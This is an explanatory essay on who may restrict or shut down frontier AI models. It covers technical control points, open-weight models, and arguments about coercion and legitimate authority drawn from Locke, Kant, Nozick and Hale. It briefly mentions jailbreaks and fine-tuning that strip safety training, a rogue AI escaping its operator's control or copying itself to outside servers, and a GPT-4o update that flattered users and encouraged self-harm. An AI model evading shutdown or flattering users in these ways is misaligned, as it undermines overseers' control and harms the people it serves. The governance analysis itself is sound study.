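# Who may enforce usage restrictions and shutdowns on frontier AI systems, and with what authority

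## How a frontier model is limited or switched off, and who can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and restrict how customers may use them. A usage restriction is a rule about who may use a model or for what. It can appear in a contract or a law, or the developer can train the model to refuse prohibited requests. A shutdown stops a model for all its users, while a suspension closes a single account.

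Some proposals would give governments a role in restricting or shutting down frontier models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but expected it to fall short. They considered a supervisory authority with power to punish non-compliance, or a licence for deploying frontier models. In November 2026 a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The British government had rejected a "kill switch" amendment that Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It said that blocking models at home would not stop people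 elsewhere from building or misusing them, according to an executive of the software firm ThoughtSpot in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

### The points of control

The idea of an emergency stop comes from refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process once conditions turn hazardous. An AI model has no single emergency stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model depends on several layers of software and hardware, that the developer may not own all of them, and that each layer allows both narrow and broad interventions.

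The refusals that the developer trains into the model are the restriction closest to the user. They take effect immediately, because the refusal is the model's reply, and they apply to everyone, including a toxicologist with a good reason to ask about a poison. Changing them takes further training. They fail against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

Developers also add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Classifiers act in the time it takes the model to reply, and the developer can adjust them without changing the model. They can also block innocent requests that resemble forbidden ones.

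A developer can also close a user's account within minutes. This mostly affects only that customer, though the customer may be a company with thousands of users of its own. Finding the right account takes longer. Developers check customers' identities and monitor for misuse, but a determined offender can still try again under another name.

The developer can also withdraw the whole model or replace it with an earlier version. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI says it can halt an internal research job within 35 seconds of the instruction (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*). Many people depend on a public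 product, however. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals were among the users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when it went offline in June 2026, and Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects careful buyers to start paying for backups.

Many developers rent the computers on which their models run, so a cloud company can cut off a developer much as the developer can cut off a customer. But the cloud company knows far less about what the developer is doing than the developer knows about its own customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that a provider has billing records and basic data on how customers use its hardware. With these, it can probably tell the training of a large model from its everyday use and measure how much computing power each consumes. It cannot check what data went into a model without access to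 the customer's code and data. Cancelling a developer's contract stops every product the developer runs there and cuts off everyone who uses them. Some AI firms own their data centres, and for them this point of control adds no outside check.

A data centre's operator can disconnect anything from a single chip to the entire building. Chip makers may eventually gain some control through hardware features. Internet carriers can cut a site off from the internet, but only if they find and block every route.

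Cutting the electricity is the crudest way to switch off a model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The utility can disconnect a site from the grid, but in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting the power would also interrupt service for everyone else who rents space in the building. Finding the building may be hard too, since running a model takes much less computing power than training it, and the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

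The developer therefore has most of the fast, precise controls. Officials have none of these, so in an emergency they would have to ask or order a private company to use one. That gives companies a practical advantage in any dispute over who should decide, though it doesn't establish who ought to.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these controls depend on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on computers its developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If the servers stop responding, no one can use the model, so a developer can withdraw it within hours.

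The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update, but it has no way to reverse this release. Taking down the original file would make the model harder to find, but every existing copy would still work.

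A user who runs the model at home can also remove the softer limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that such a user can switch off the content filters around the model. The user can also alter the refusals trained into the weights by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how malicious users can undo a developer's safety training this way, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

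The most important decision about an open-weight model comes before publication, when the developer can still leave dangerous knowledge out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous text from the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a result in which such filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning biological hazards through fine-tuning as safeguards added after the main training did. The method is promising but unproven as a general remedy. A separate team found its own version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, and enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard.

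Open-weight models also limit what stopping a hosted model can achieve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months. If a government or developer withdraws a hosted model because of one dangerous capability, it may delay access to that capability by less than a year.

### Ability, legal power and legitimate authority

Arguments about shutdowns often treat three separate questions as one. The first is who is able to stop a system, which depends on who controls the passwords, servers and cables. The second is who has the legal power to stop it, meaning a capacity, given by law, to change what others must or may do. The third is who has legitimate authority, meaning a moral right to make and enforce binding decisions.

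Someone can have the technical ability to limit or switch off a frontier model without the legal power to do so, or the reverse. A cloud engineer may be able to switch off a customer's servers even when doing so breaches the company's contract. A court may order a developer to recall an open-weight model, but the developer will be unable to comply. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but only Anthropic could carry out the order. Because the company could not check users' nationalities in real time, it took both models offline for everyone.

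Private companies hold legal powers too. When a customer accepts a developer's terms of service, the developer gains the power to end that customer's permission to use the model. Unlike a statute, this power applies only to people who accepted the terms. That is one reason philosophers set a higher standard for the legitimacy of state authority.

Theorists distinguish authority in fact from authority by right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule, even if that belief is mistaken. Authority by right has several definitions. On the weakest, the state is justified in issuing and enforcing commands, whether or not anyone has a duty to comply. On a stronger one, its commands can create moral duties. The strongest adds a claim-right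 to rule, with matching duties on its subjects. A developer could be justified in enforcing its terms without having a right to rule its customers.

Legitimacy also has two senses. In Max Weber's sociology, a regime is legitimate when its people believe in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the normative sense, in which legitimacy depends on whether the power is justified. John Rawls applied the normative sense to coercive power, while Joseph Raz applied it to authority. For Raz, an effective authority claims that others must obey it, and it is legitimate if that claim is right. When an AI developer closes an account, the question of legitimacy arises on Rawls's view only if the closure is coercive, but on Raz's view it arises as soon as the developer claims the right to set binding rules for other people.

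### When a limit is coercive

So the meaning of coercion matters a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* starts its account of the modern debate with the conditions Robert Nozick proposed in 1969. In simplified form, one party coerces another if it wants to stop the other from doing something and says it will attach a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than refraining, and the other believes this and refrains, partly to avoid the consequence.

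A developer's warning that it will suspend anyone who writes malware can meet every condition in this account of coercion, but so can a shopkeeper's refusal to hand over goods without payment, which nobody calls coercion. The account therefore needs a baseline against which to compare the threatened outcome. The most influential is Alan Wertheimer's moral baseline. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, often because it would violate his rights, and it coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, a utility that cuts off a customer for not paying the bill is engaging in ordinary commerce rather than coercion.

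If coercion always involves making people worse off than they ought to be, it is hard to describe justified law enforcement as coercion. Nozick's account also leaves out direct force and covers only threats, but a shutdown often removes an option without any threat. An older tradition, running from Aquinas through Kant, centres on the enforcement of decisions. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) contrasts an account of this kind with what he calls the "pressure" approach, which Nozick began.

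Coercion can be defined to cover both, as making someone comply by force or by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. J. R. Lucas, writing in 1966, thought that force includes preventing a man from doing what he "otherwise could have done by himself alone". Nobody can use a hosted model alone, because every answer requires the developer's machines. By that test, a developer that stops running the model uses no force, while an official who seizes a computer with an open-weight model on it does.

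### One forbidden use, four possible responses

A hypothetical firm, Northgate, pays a developer for access to a hosted model and accepts terms that forbid breaking into other people's computers. It then has the model write programs that probe hospital networks for weaknesses, and runs those programs on servers rented from the cloud company that also hosts the model.

The developer can see the requests. The contract terms and its control over its own service let it block them, suspend Northgate or end the contract. If it has mistaken honest security work for misuse, Northgate may have a claim for breach of contract, depending on what the terms allow. The developer cannot search Northgate's offices or stop it from switching to an open-weight model.

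Under its contract with Northgate, the cloud company can close the rented servers, probably after a tip, since it can tell little from its own records about what the programs do. Under its separate contract with the developer, it could press the developer to police its customers better. Cancelling that contract would cut off every other user of the model because of Northgate.

A regulator has only the powers the law gives it. Under a suitable statute, it might order the developer to fix its safeguards, fine the developer for failing to do so, or require the cloud company to restrict Northgate's access. Without such a statute, it may have to use a law made for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Anyone subject to its orders can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful.

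A court can act only after someone brings a case. A hospital might sue, or a prosecutor might charge Northgate with a crime, and the judge could then order the firm to stop, award damages or impose a sentence. The judge could also side with Northgate against the developer. The state can enforce the judgment by force, which neither company can do. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route when private firms will not shut a system down voluntarily, though they accept that it takes time.

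On Wertheimer's test, the developer has not coerced Northgate, because a customer that breaks the terms has no claim to continued service. Suppose instead that the developer threatens to cut Northgate off unless it stops buying from a rival. The developer would use the same shutdown control, and the contract may even permit this. Whether the threat is coercive depends on what Northgate is entitled to, and contract law, competition law and morality may each give a different answer.

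### Public monopoly, private enforcement or a mixture

There are three positions on who may enforce limits and shutdowns. The first is public monopoly, under which only the state, or those acting under its authorisation and control, may coerce. Developers could still decline to serve a customer, but they would need a public mandate for anything that amounted to coercion. The second is private enforcement, whose defenders hold that contract, property and the right to prevent harm give companies enough standing of their own. The third combines the two. The state might delegate part of its power to private bodies that it supervises or, as the California panel proposes, let the developer act first and step in only if the developer fails.

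Should the power to limit and shut down frontier models belong to the state alone, to the companies that run them, or to both? If both hold it, who is responsible for a wrong decision? The answers depend largely on whether withdrawing a model is still an ordinary refusal to do business once hospitals and ministries rely on it, and on whether the state can be trusted with a shutdown power that other people would have to carry out.

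## Arguments for reserving coercion to the state

Defenders of public monopoly often begin with the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state as the body that succeeds in claiming a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. He chose force because he thought no goal could distinguish states from other associations. He saw force as the tool peculiar to the state, though not its normal or only one. He also treated the monopoly as a modern development, because many earlier institutions, beginning with the kin group, routinely used violence.

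This definition can be used to recognise a state, but it doesn't justify the state's monopoly. Weber meant "legitimate" in a sociological sense, so a dictatorship whose subjects believe in its rule fits the definition as well as a democracy does. Anyone who wants to bar companies from shutting down models must also explain why the monopoly is good.

Weber's definition also allows other institutions and individuals to use force as far as the state permits, so a state could license AI developers to seize stolen copies of their models and still hold its monopoly. The definition covers only physical force, so a developer that closes an account does not infringe the monopoly. The argument for taking enforcement out of private hands comes instead from John Locke and Immanuel Kant.

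### Locke on judging one's own case

Locke's *Second Treatise on Government* (1689) starts from people who have no government but are subject to the law of nature. Each of them has the power to punish anyone who breaks that law, in serious cases with death. Locke thought this arrangement would work badly for three reasons. The first, in the passage in *Of Property and Government*, is the lack of a settled, known law. Any reasonable person can understand the law of nature, but people resist applying it to themselves because self-interest biases them and many have never studied it. The second is the lack of an impartial judge, since everyone is both judge and executioner. The third is that people often lack the strength to carry out a just sentence.

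Each person hands the power to punish to the community. The community then settles disputes by standing rules that are the same for everyone, and authorises particular people to enforce them. Individuals may no longer judge for themselves, except where they cannot appeal to the law for protection.

In the hypothetical Northgate case, a firm used a hosted model to probe hospital networks. The developer wrote the rule against breaking into computers, decides whether Northgate broke it, and closes the account. It may also gain or lose money by the decision. This makes it the kind of biased judge Locke worried about. Locke also worried that people without a state would often lack the power to carry out their judgments, but that doesn't apply here because the state is weaker than the developer.

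Developers also know more than officials do, because they see the requests and understand the model. Locke blames both ignorance and bias when people apply the law badly, so this knowledge counts in developers' favor. But it does not remove their bias, since the engineers who best understand a model work for the firm that loses revenue when the model goes offline. Locke's reasoning therefore supports having the developer supply the facts and somebody else make the decision, at least when there is time. During an attack in progress, his exception for people who cannot turn to the law may cover a developer that acts alone.

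A private firm could try to remove the bias, for example by publishing stable rules and sending disputes to an independent tribunal. Locke's argument gives no reason in principle to reject this, because it recommends the state for doing a job better than private people would. *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh 2026), a review of two recent books by philosophers and legal scholars, explains that on the Lockean view public and private bodies are interchangeable, and the choice between them depends on which is more capable. Still, a developer that sets up a tribunal voluntarily can usually abolish it after an unfavorable ruling, which is a practical reason to require one by law.

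Governments also break the law, as Locke expected. Mack's *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke* explains that a government forfeits its authority when it violates its subjects' rights or even when it fails to protect them. People may then resist it and replace it. A developer, like any citizen, could use this argument to defend refusing an unlawful order. Claiming the forfeited power for itself would be a much bigger step, because a company that judged everyone would bring back the problem that government was meant to solve. The argument from failure to protect helps developers a little more. If a state had no means of stopping a dangerous AI system, its claim to exclusive control would be weaker, but a single gap in the law is poor evidence that a government has lost its authority altogether.

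### Kant on why good judgement is not enough

Kant thought the problem would remain even if everyone were fair and well informed. Ripstein (2009) reconstructs the argument of Kant's *Doctrine of Right* in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*. Kant asks how a state can do things to people that none of its officials could do as private individuals, such as taxing them, imprisoning them or settling their disputes. His answer has three parts, on making, enforcing and applying rules.

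The argument about making rules uses the example of property:

1. People must be able to own things. Otherwise they could use objects only when this suited other people's purposes.
2. Someone acquires an unowned thing by taking control of it and giving a sign that he means to keep it. He does not need to consult anyone.
3. His act puts everyone else under a new duty to leave the thing alone, even when he is not using it.
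4. One private person's will cannot be a law for another.
5. The act therefore binds other people only if everyone, including them, has authorised a general power to acquire things.

Only a public authority can give this authorisation, which Ripstein calls "omnilateral", meaning that it comes from everyone rather than from one person's unilateral will.

The philosopher John Simmons objected that people impose duties on one another all the time by writing wills, occupying public tennis courts, registering patents and buying rare stamps that other collectors were saving up for. Ripstein replies that wills, public courts and patents already depend on public institutions. An inventor who registered an idea with a neighbour would gain no right to stop anyone from copying it. Buying the stamp needs no such institution, but it creates no new duty, because the other collectors were never free to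 take the stamp. They have lost only the hope of buying it.

An AI developer that stops selling access to a model is like the person who buys the stamp. Its customers lose an option, but if no contract promises them continued service, their rights have not changed. If the developer instead forbade everyone to use any open-weight model for biology, and tried to enforce this against people who had never dealt with it, it would be claiming to create a duty for strangers. On Kant's view it could not do this, however sensible the rule. Terms of service are an intermediate case. Kant accepted that private associations can have rules and ways of settling disputes, but their members may leave, and the associations have no authority of their own to make them stay.

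Kant's argument about enforcement assumes that people already agree on who owns what. If Ann leaves Ben's goods alone without any assurance that he will do the same for her, her restraint leaves her belongings subject to his choices. Ripstein imagines a neighbour with guard dogs and weapons who takes what he wants. It may be prudent to give in to him, but his strength gives him no right to her goods. A kind neighbour would not solve the problem, because Ann would still depend on his kindness. If she used force to recover her goods, he could treat that as an attack and resist. Thomas Hobbes also argued that people need assurance before they cooperate, but his reason was that no one wants to be taken advantage of, while Kant's is that no one can rightly be made to serve another person's purposes. A public power solves this by guaranteeing a remedy, so that if Ben destroys Ann's pen, he owes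 her another.

The argument about applying rules starts from the fact that people can honestly disagree about how a rule applies to a particular case. Northgate might believe that a hospital had agreed to its tests, while the developer believed that it had not. Neither has to accept the other's reading of the contract. A court can settle the dispute, and Ripstein says its decision is final "not because it could not make a mistake" but because it has public authority to decide for everyone.

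The developer's superior knowledge therefore gives it no authority. That knowledge might make it an excellent witness, but a firm that judged every case correctly would still be one private party deciding for another. This conclusion is hard to accept in an emergency, when a correct decision by a body without authority could save lives.

Kant's account of self-defence somewhat weakens the case for reserving coercion to the state. A person has a right to his own body without the state granting it, so he may repel an attacker on his own judgement. Where there is a government, a court can examine the act afterwards and may find that he was the aggressor. A developer could similarly stop a dangerous use first and answer for it later. But Ripstein is discussing defence of one's own person and of things in one's physical possession, while misuse of a model mostly threatens strangers. A developer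 has a stronger case for switching off its own servers than for interfering with somebody else's.

Kant is stricter than Locke about lawless officials. His argument for public law supports officials only while they act under that law. Each part of the argument requires a different branch of government: a legislature to make the rules, an executive to enforce them and courts to apply them. An executive that acts without legal authority is only exercising its own unilateral choice, as a private person would. If officials could change the rule to suit the case in front of them, there would be "only force, not law". A minister who ordered a shutdown without statutory authority would therefore have no better standing than the developer.

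The argument is also incomplete because, as Ripstein notes, showing the need for a will that speaks for everyone doesn't explain how one is possible. Real legislatures decide by majority, and it takes further argument to show that their laws express the will of people who voted the other way. This is even harder to show for AI, because a popular model has users in many countries, and most of them have no vote in the legislature that might shut it down.

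### Whether the state may hire a company to do it

Even if only a public authority can bind everyone, it might still pay a private company to act for it. Much of the debate about private prisons and welfare contractors concerns results, such as whether conditions get worse. As Volokh points out, someone who objects only to bad results has no reason to oppose a contractor that performs as well as the state. The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel want an argument against using contractors that would hold even when they perform that well.

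*Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel, 2015) argues that privatisation cuts the link between citizens and decisions, and so erodes political engagement and shared responsibility. Their *Inherently Public Goods* (2024) goes further, claiming that private entities cannot provide certain goods even in principle. Criminal punishment is a central example, since on this view a company can lock up an offender but cannot punish him in the public's name.

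*Reclaiming the Public* argues that, for some functions, people are free and equal only if they author the rules that govern them. Those who make the rules must therefore act in the people's name. This means their decisions must reflect the people's own perspective and be attributable to the people, who then share responsibility for them. The book holds that a truly public institution can meet these conditions but an individual cannot.

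Volokh, who says he comes from a Lockean perspective, does not think the argument succeeds. He warns against assuming that officials serve the public while companies care only about profit. In his view, Israel's Supreme Court made this mistake in 2009, when it struck down a law allowing private prisons. The court held that a prison firm's economic motives violated inmates' human rights even if the firm treated them exactly as a public prison would. But the people running a private prison may be former prison officials who care about the work, and some public employees care only about their pay.

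He also argues that a government can write public-law standards into a contract, or that a legislature can impose them by statute. American courts already give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other inmates. This answers the complaint that contractors escape the rules that bind officials. It answers Dorfman and Harel's point about who makes the decision less well, because a contractor can obey every clause and still decide whatever the contract leaves open according to its own priorities.

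Their dispute is about work that a government contracts out, but restricting a commercial AI model did not begin as government work. A developer that refuses to serve Northgate doesn't claim to punish anyone on behalf of the public. Dorfman and Harel's argument would apply more directly if a state asked developers to decide who had committed a computer crime and to punish them with a ban from AI services.

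In *The Privatized State*, Cordelli makes the Kantian version of the case, arguing that widespread privatisation brings back the defects of life without a state. Her central claim, as quoted by her critic Maffettone, is that privatisation makes people's rights and duties depend on the "merely unilateral will of private actors". Another critic, Icardi, in an essay also called *The Privatized State*, illustrates the worry with managed care organisations, private firms that administer health coverage. These firms are supposed to carry out policy, but they end up making it when they decide what care each patient is entitled to.

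Cordelli argues that although citizens already delegate power to civil servants, private actors such as companies cannot meet the conditions for valid delegation. One condition is authorisation. A people has no moral right to give up its ability to govern itself, so it cannot hand over its public functions without limit. Another is representation. Suppose a contract has two reasonable readings and a company manager picks one because it is more profitable. A public representative could not properly act for that reason, so the manager is not representing the public, even if the government appointed the company lawfully.

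Cordelli accepts that civil servants also shape the law when they use their discretion, and she wants elected representatives to oversee them and citizens to have a say in their decisions. Volokh's point about contracts also applies here, since a government could demand similar oversight of a contractor. How much discretion the contractor has seems to matter more than who employs its staff. If a law required a developer to withdraw a model whenever a government test found that the model could copy itself to outside servers, the developer would be carrying out a public decision. If the law instead required developers to withdraw any model they considered too risky, the decision would be theirs, and Cordelli's objection would apply.

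The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different reason to distrust private control. According to Cordelli, he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that no one has arbitrary power to interfere with a person by reducing her options. Cordelli's own idea of independence doesn't depend on options. It requires that a person's ability to pursue her ends not be subject to someone else's unilateral will. In her example, many people think that relying on charity from rich donors is incompatible with freedom, but a donor adds to people's options, so it is not obvious how Pettit's definition accounts for the problem.

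If a hospital depends on a hosted model that the developer can withdraw whenever it likes, the hospital may be subject to domination in Pettit's sense, even if the developer never withdraws it. This depends on whether ending a service counts as interference or merely takes back an option the developer supplied. Cordelli can object to the hospital's dependence without settling that question.

Giving a minister the same unchecked power would not solve the problem on either view. Ripstein notes that Pettit defends the separation of powers because general rules and divided institutions make arbitrary power harder to organise. Pettit's concern is as much a reason for judicial review of government shutdowns as for limits on developers. A developer's power over the hospital would also become less arbitrary if it had to give notice, explain its decision and accept an independent appeal, so non-domination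 makes a weaker case for a state monopoly than Kant's argument does.

### Enforcement between states

A state's monopoly of force ends at its border, so it can order a shutdown at home while an operator abroad keeps running a copy of the same model. The British government made a similar objection to a kill switch. The problem is most serious with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, because one country's project could endanger all the others.

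Kant compared states to individuals who have no government over them. Ripstein explains that each state may then do what seems right to it, including striking against an attack it only expects. Two states can each honestly believe the other is the aggressor, with nobody entitled to decide between them. Alliances do not solve this, because a state may leave one it thinks will drag it into other members' disputes. *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says Kant insisted on international institutions to keep the peace. But he asked less of states than of individuals, concluding only that states must bring their disputes before a court.

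A draft treaty shows how difficult it is to go further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about five times that many. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

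Each member would enforce these limits on its own territory. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body would monitor compliance. A country that suspected another member of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then turn to the Council. If the Council found a violation, it could require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions under Article XII.

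Any treaty member could take actions including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes against any country or group, inside or outside the treaty, on "credible evidence" that it was trying to build superintelligence. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

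Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence. They admit that similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated, but they think open rules would deter violators and make abuse less likely. Their precedents include the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states use force to stop dangerous technologies, but not that they had the authority to do so, which is the issue in Kant's argument.

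The draft reduces some of the uncertainty that troubled Kant. Unauthorised training that breaks the limits counts automatically as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. But the attacking state still decides whether its evidence is credible, and the Council reviews the decision only afterwards. The Council has two members and acts by consensus, so a finding against the United States or China would apparently need the accused country's own vote. Locke's objection to people judging their own cases therefore applies to the treaty's two most powerful members.

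Countries outside the treaty are in a worse position than members because they have not agreed to the limits and have no vote on the Council, but could still be attacked. Members may withdraw, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they must give 12 months' notice, during which the Council and the technical body can act to make sure they do not keep the means to build superintelligence. It is unclear how Kant's argument would let a coalition bind a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues instead argue from the danger that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, self-defence is a serious argument, but the treaty would also permit an unjustified attack if the danger is much smaller or the evidence is poor.

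The treaty's proponents also respond to the fear that governments would abuse these powers. The treaty would concentrate computing hardware and track researchers, and they accept that this could help an authoritarian state. But they argue that without the treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. States that watch one another may look safer than that. This comparison assumes that superintelligence is achievable and that its owners could control it. It has little bearing on whether a government should be able to switch off an ordinary commercial model.

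Force might rarely be necessary. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once political leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce restrictions. That depends on governments being rational and sharing this view of the risk. Scher and colleagues want force available against governments that do not, and they point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI also argues that a coalition could deter and detect outsiders through its control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Much of that control depends on private companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the chipmaking machines, so even a treaty between governments would need those firms to comply.

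No government has adopted the draft. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still say that the political will for it does not exist.

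## Arguments for letting private parties enforce limits

A developer that withdraws its model only ends its own service, usually under terms its customers accepted. Defenders of private enforcement conclude that the developer can limit or shut down the model without coercing anyone, and so needs no public mandate.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard held a strict version of this view, in which only physical violence counts as coercion. In an article on Mises Daily, he criticises Friedrich Hayek for treating even a nagging spouse as coercive. Rothbard replies that either partner is free to leave, so staying is voluntary. By the same reasoning, a developer that drops a customer is only leaving a relationship that the customer was also free to leave.

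### Threats, offers and the customer's alternatives

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" gives more weight to the customer's position. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can each tell someone to pay or die, but only the company is making an offer, because refusing it would leave the person no worse off than in the normal and expected course of events.

Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every day but promises to skip one day's beating if the slave performs some task. This proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the baseline without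 beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

Under this rule, an ordinary refusal to sell can also count as a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts demanding that the addict also do a disagreeable task. Nobody owes the addict drugs, but he prefers the usual sale, so that becomes the baseline and the new demand is a threat.

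Suppose a small translation agency pays for a hosted model. The developer gives 30 days' notice, as the contract requires, that customers may no longer use the model to work for gambling companies. Gambling clients provide a third of the agency's income, so it must drop them or lose the model.

If two rival models do the work equally well at the same price, the agency loses a few days moving its files. The agency expected the service to continue, so by Nozick's rule the developer has threatened it, though the threatened loss is small. By Wertheimer's test this is not coercion, because the agency can switch. If it does switch, Nozick would not call it coerced either, because he holds that coercion occurs only when the threat works.

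Now suppose that no other model handles the agency's languages, and that the agency would go out of business without this one. The developer has done the same thing, but the agency no longer has a reasonable alternative. That satisfies only half of Wertheimer's test. The agency must also show that the developer would leave it worse off than it ought to be, and the developer may owe it only 30 days' notice.

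Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline because a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected but is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the recipient's situation with what it would be if the proposer played no part. By that comparison, closing the agency's account only removes a benefit, because the agency would have no model without the developer. He made an exception for sellers who exploit a buyer's dependence on them for something the buyer needs. The exception would more easily cover a developer that demanded ten times the usual price from the stranded agency than one that applied the same gambling rule to everyone.

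It may also matter why the agency has no alternative. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman looked for a definition of coercion that doesn't depend on first settling who has which rights. He imagined a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a bad job there. The owner coerces the man by cutting him off from better jobs. Another employer on the island who had no part in the kidnapping may exploit the man but does not coerce him. On this view, the developer would coerce the agency if it had paid rival developers not to support those languages, but not if it was merely first to support them.

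Locke defended private property, but even he thought extreme need limited an owner's right to refuse. In a passage quoted in Elizabeth Anderson's *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), he compared withholding relief from a desperate man, in order to make him a vassal, to holding a dagger to his throat. A hospital that relies on a model to treat patients might be in that man's position if it had no backup and the developer used its need to extract obedience, but a failing translation agency is not.

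### The state behind property and contract

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that property lets owners coerce other people. He pointed out that a government that protects property forces everyone else to keep away from it, even if they would use it peacefully. The owner can lift this duty for anyone he likes, and can charge for doing so. A customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying permission to eat something the law otherwise forbids him to eat. The law also stops a worker without property from farming other people's land or using their machines without permission, so he must accept some employer's terms to get food. Hale said that workers also use coercion when they win higher wages by refusing to work.

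This analysis only partly fits a hosted model. Hale distinguished powers the law gives people, such as a customer's power to keep others from his cash, from powers they would have anyway, such as a worker's power to stop working. A developer can reject a request without help from a court, but it needs the law to keep intruders out of the data centre and to deter people from stealing the weights. If it publishes the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, it depends almost entirely on the courts to enforce those limits, because it can no longer cut off access.

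Hale thought an act could be coercive without being wrong. He also warned against defining coercion as pressure that breaches a moral duty. Anyone who uses that definition must show that the pressure is wrong before calling it coercive, so they cannot then argue that it is wrong because it is coercive. The warning applies to Wertheimer's moral baseline, which came more than 60 years later. If the translation agency says the developer coerced it, it still has to explain what the developer owed it.

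Hale thought nearly all incomes resulted from private coercion, so a state that reserved all coercion in his sense for itself would have to ban ordinary trade. Supporters of a public monopoly on coercion therefore need a narrower definition, and under most narrower definitions many account closures are not coercive.

In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), the philosopher Morris Cohen compared owners with rulers. He described property as a relation between the owner and other people, centred on the right to exclude them. If a neighbour needs the owner's land or food to live, the law gives the owner a limited power to make him do what the owner wants. Cohen wrote that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", using the Roman term for a ruler's power over people.

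Cohen argued, for example, that when the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum-wage law, it transferred part of the state's sovereignty to employers. The Court changed its position in 1937, which let legislatures limit employers' power again. Cohen opposed neither private property nor government, and he wanted people to judge both by whether they served the public well. A legislature that took his advice could let developers drop most customers freely but require them to give hospitals a year's notice.

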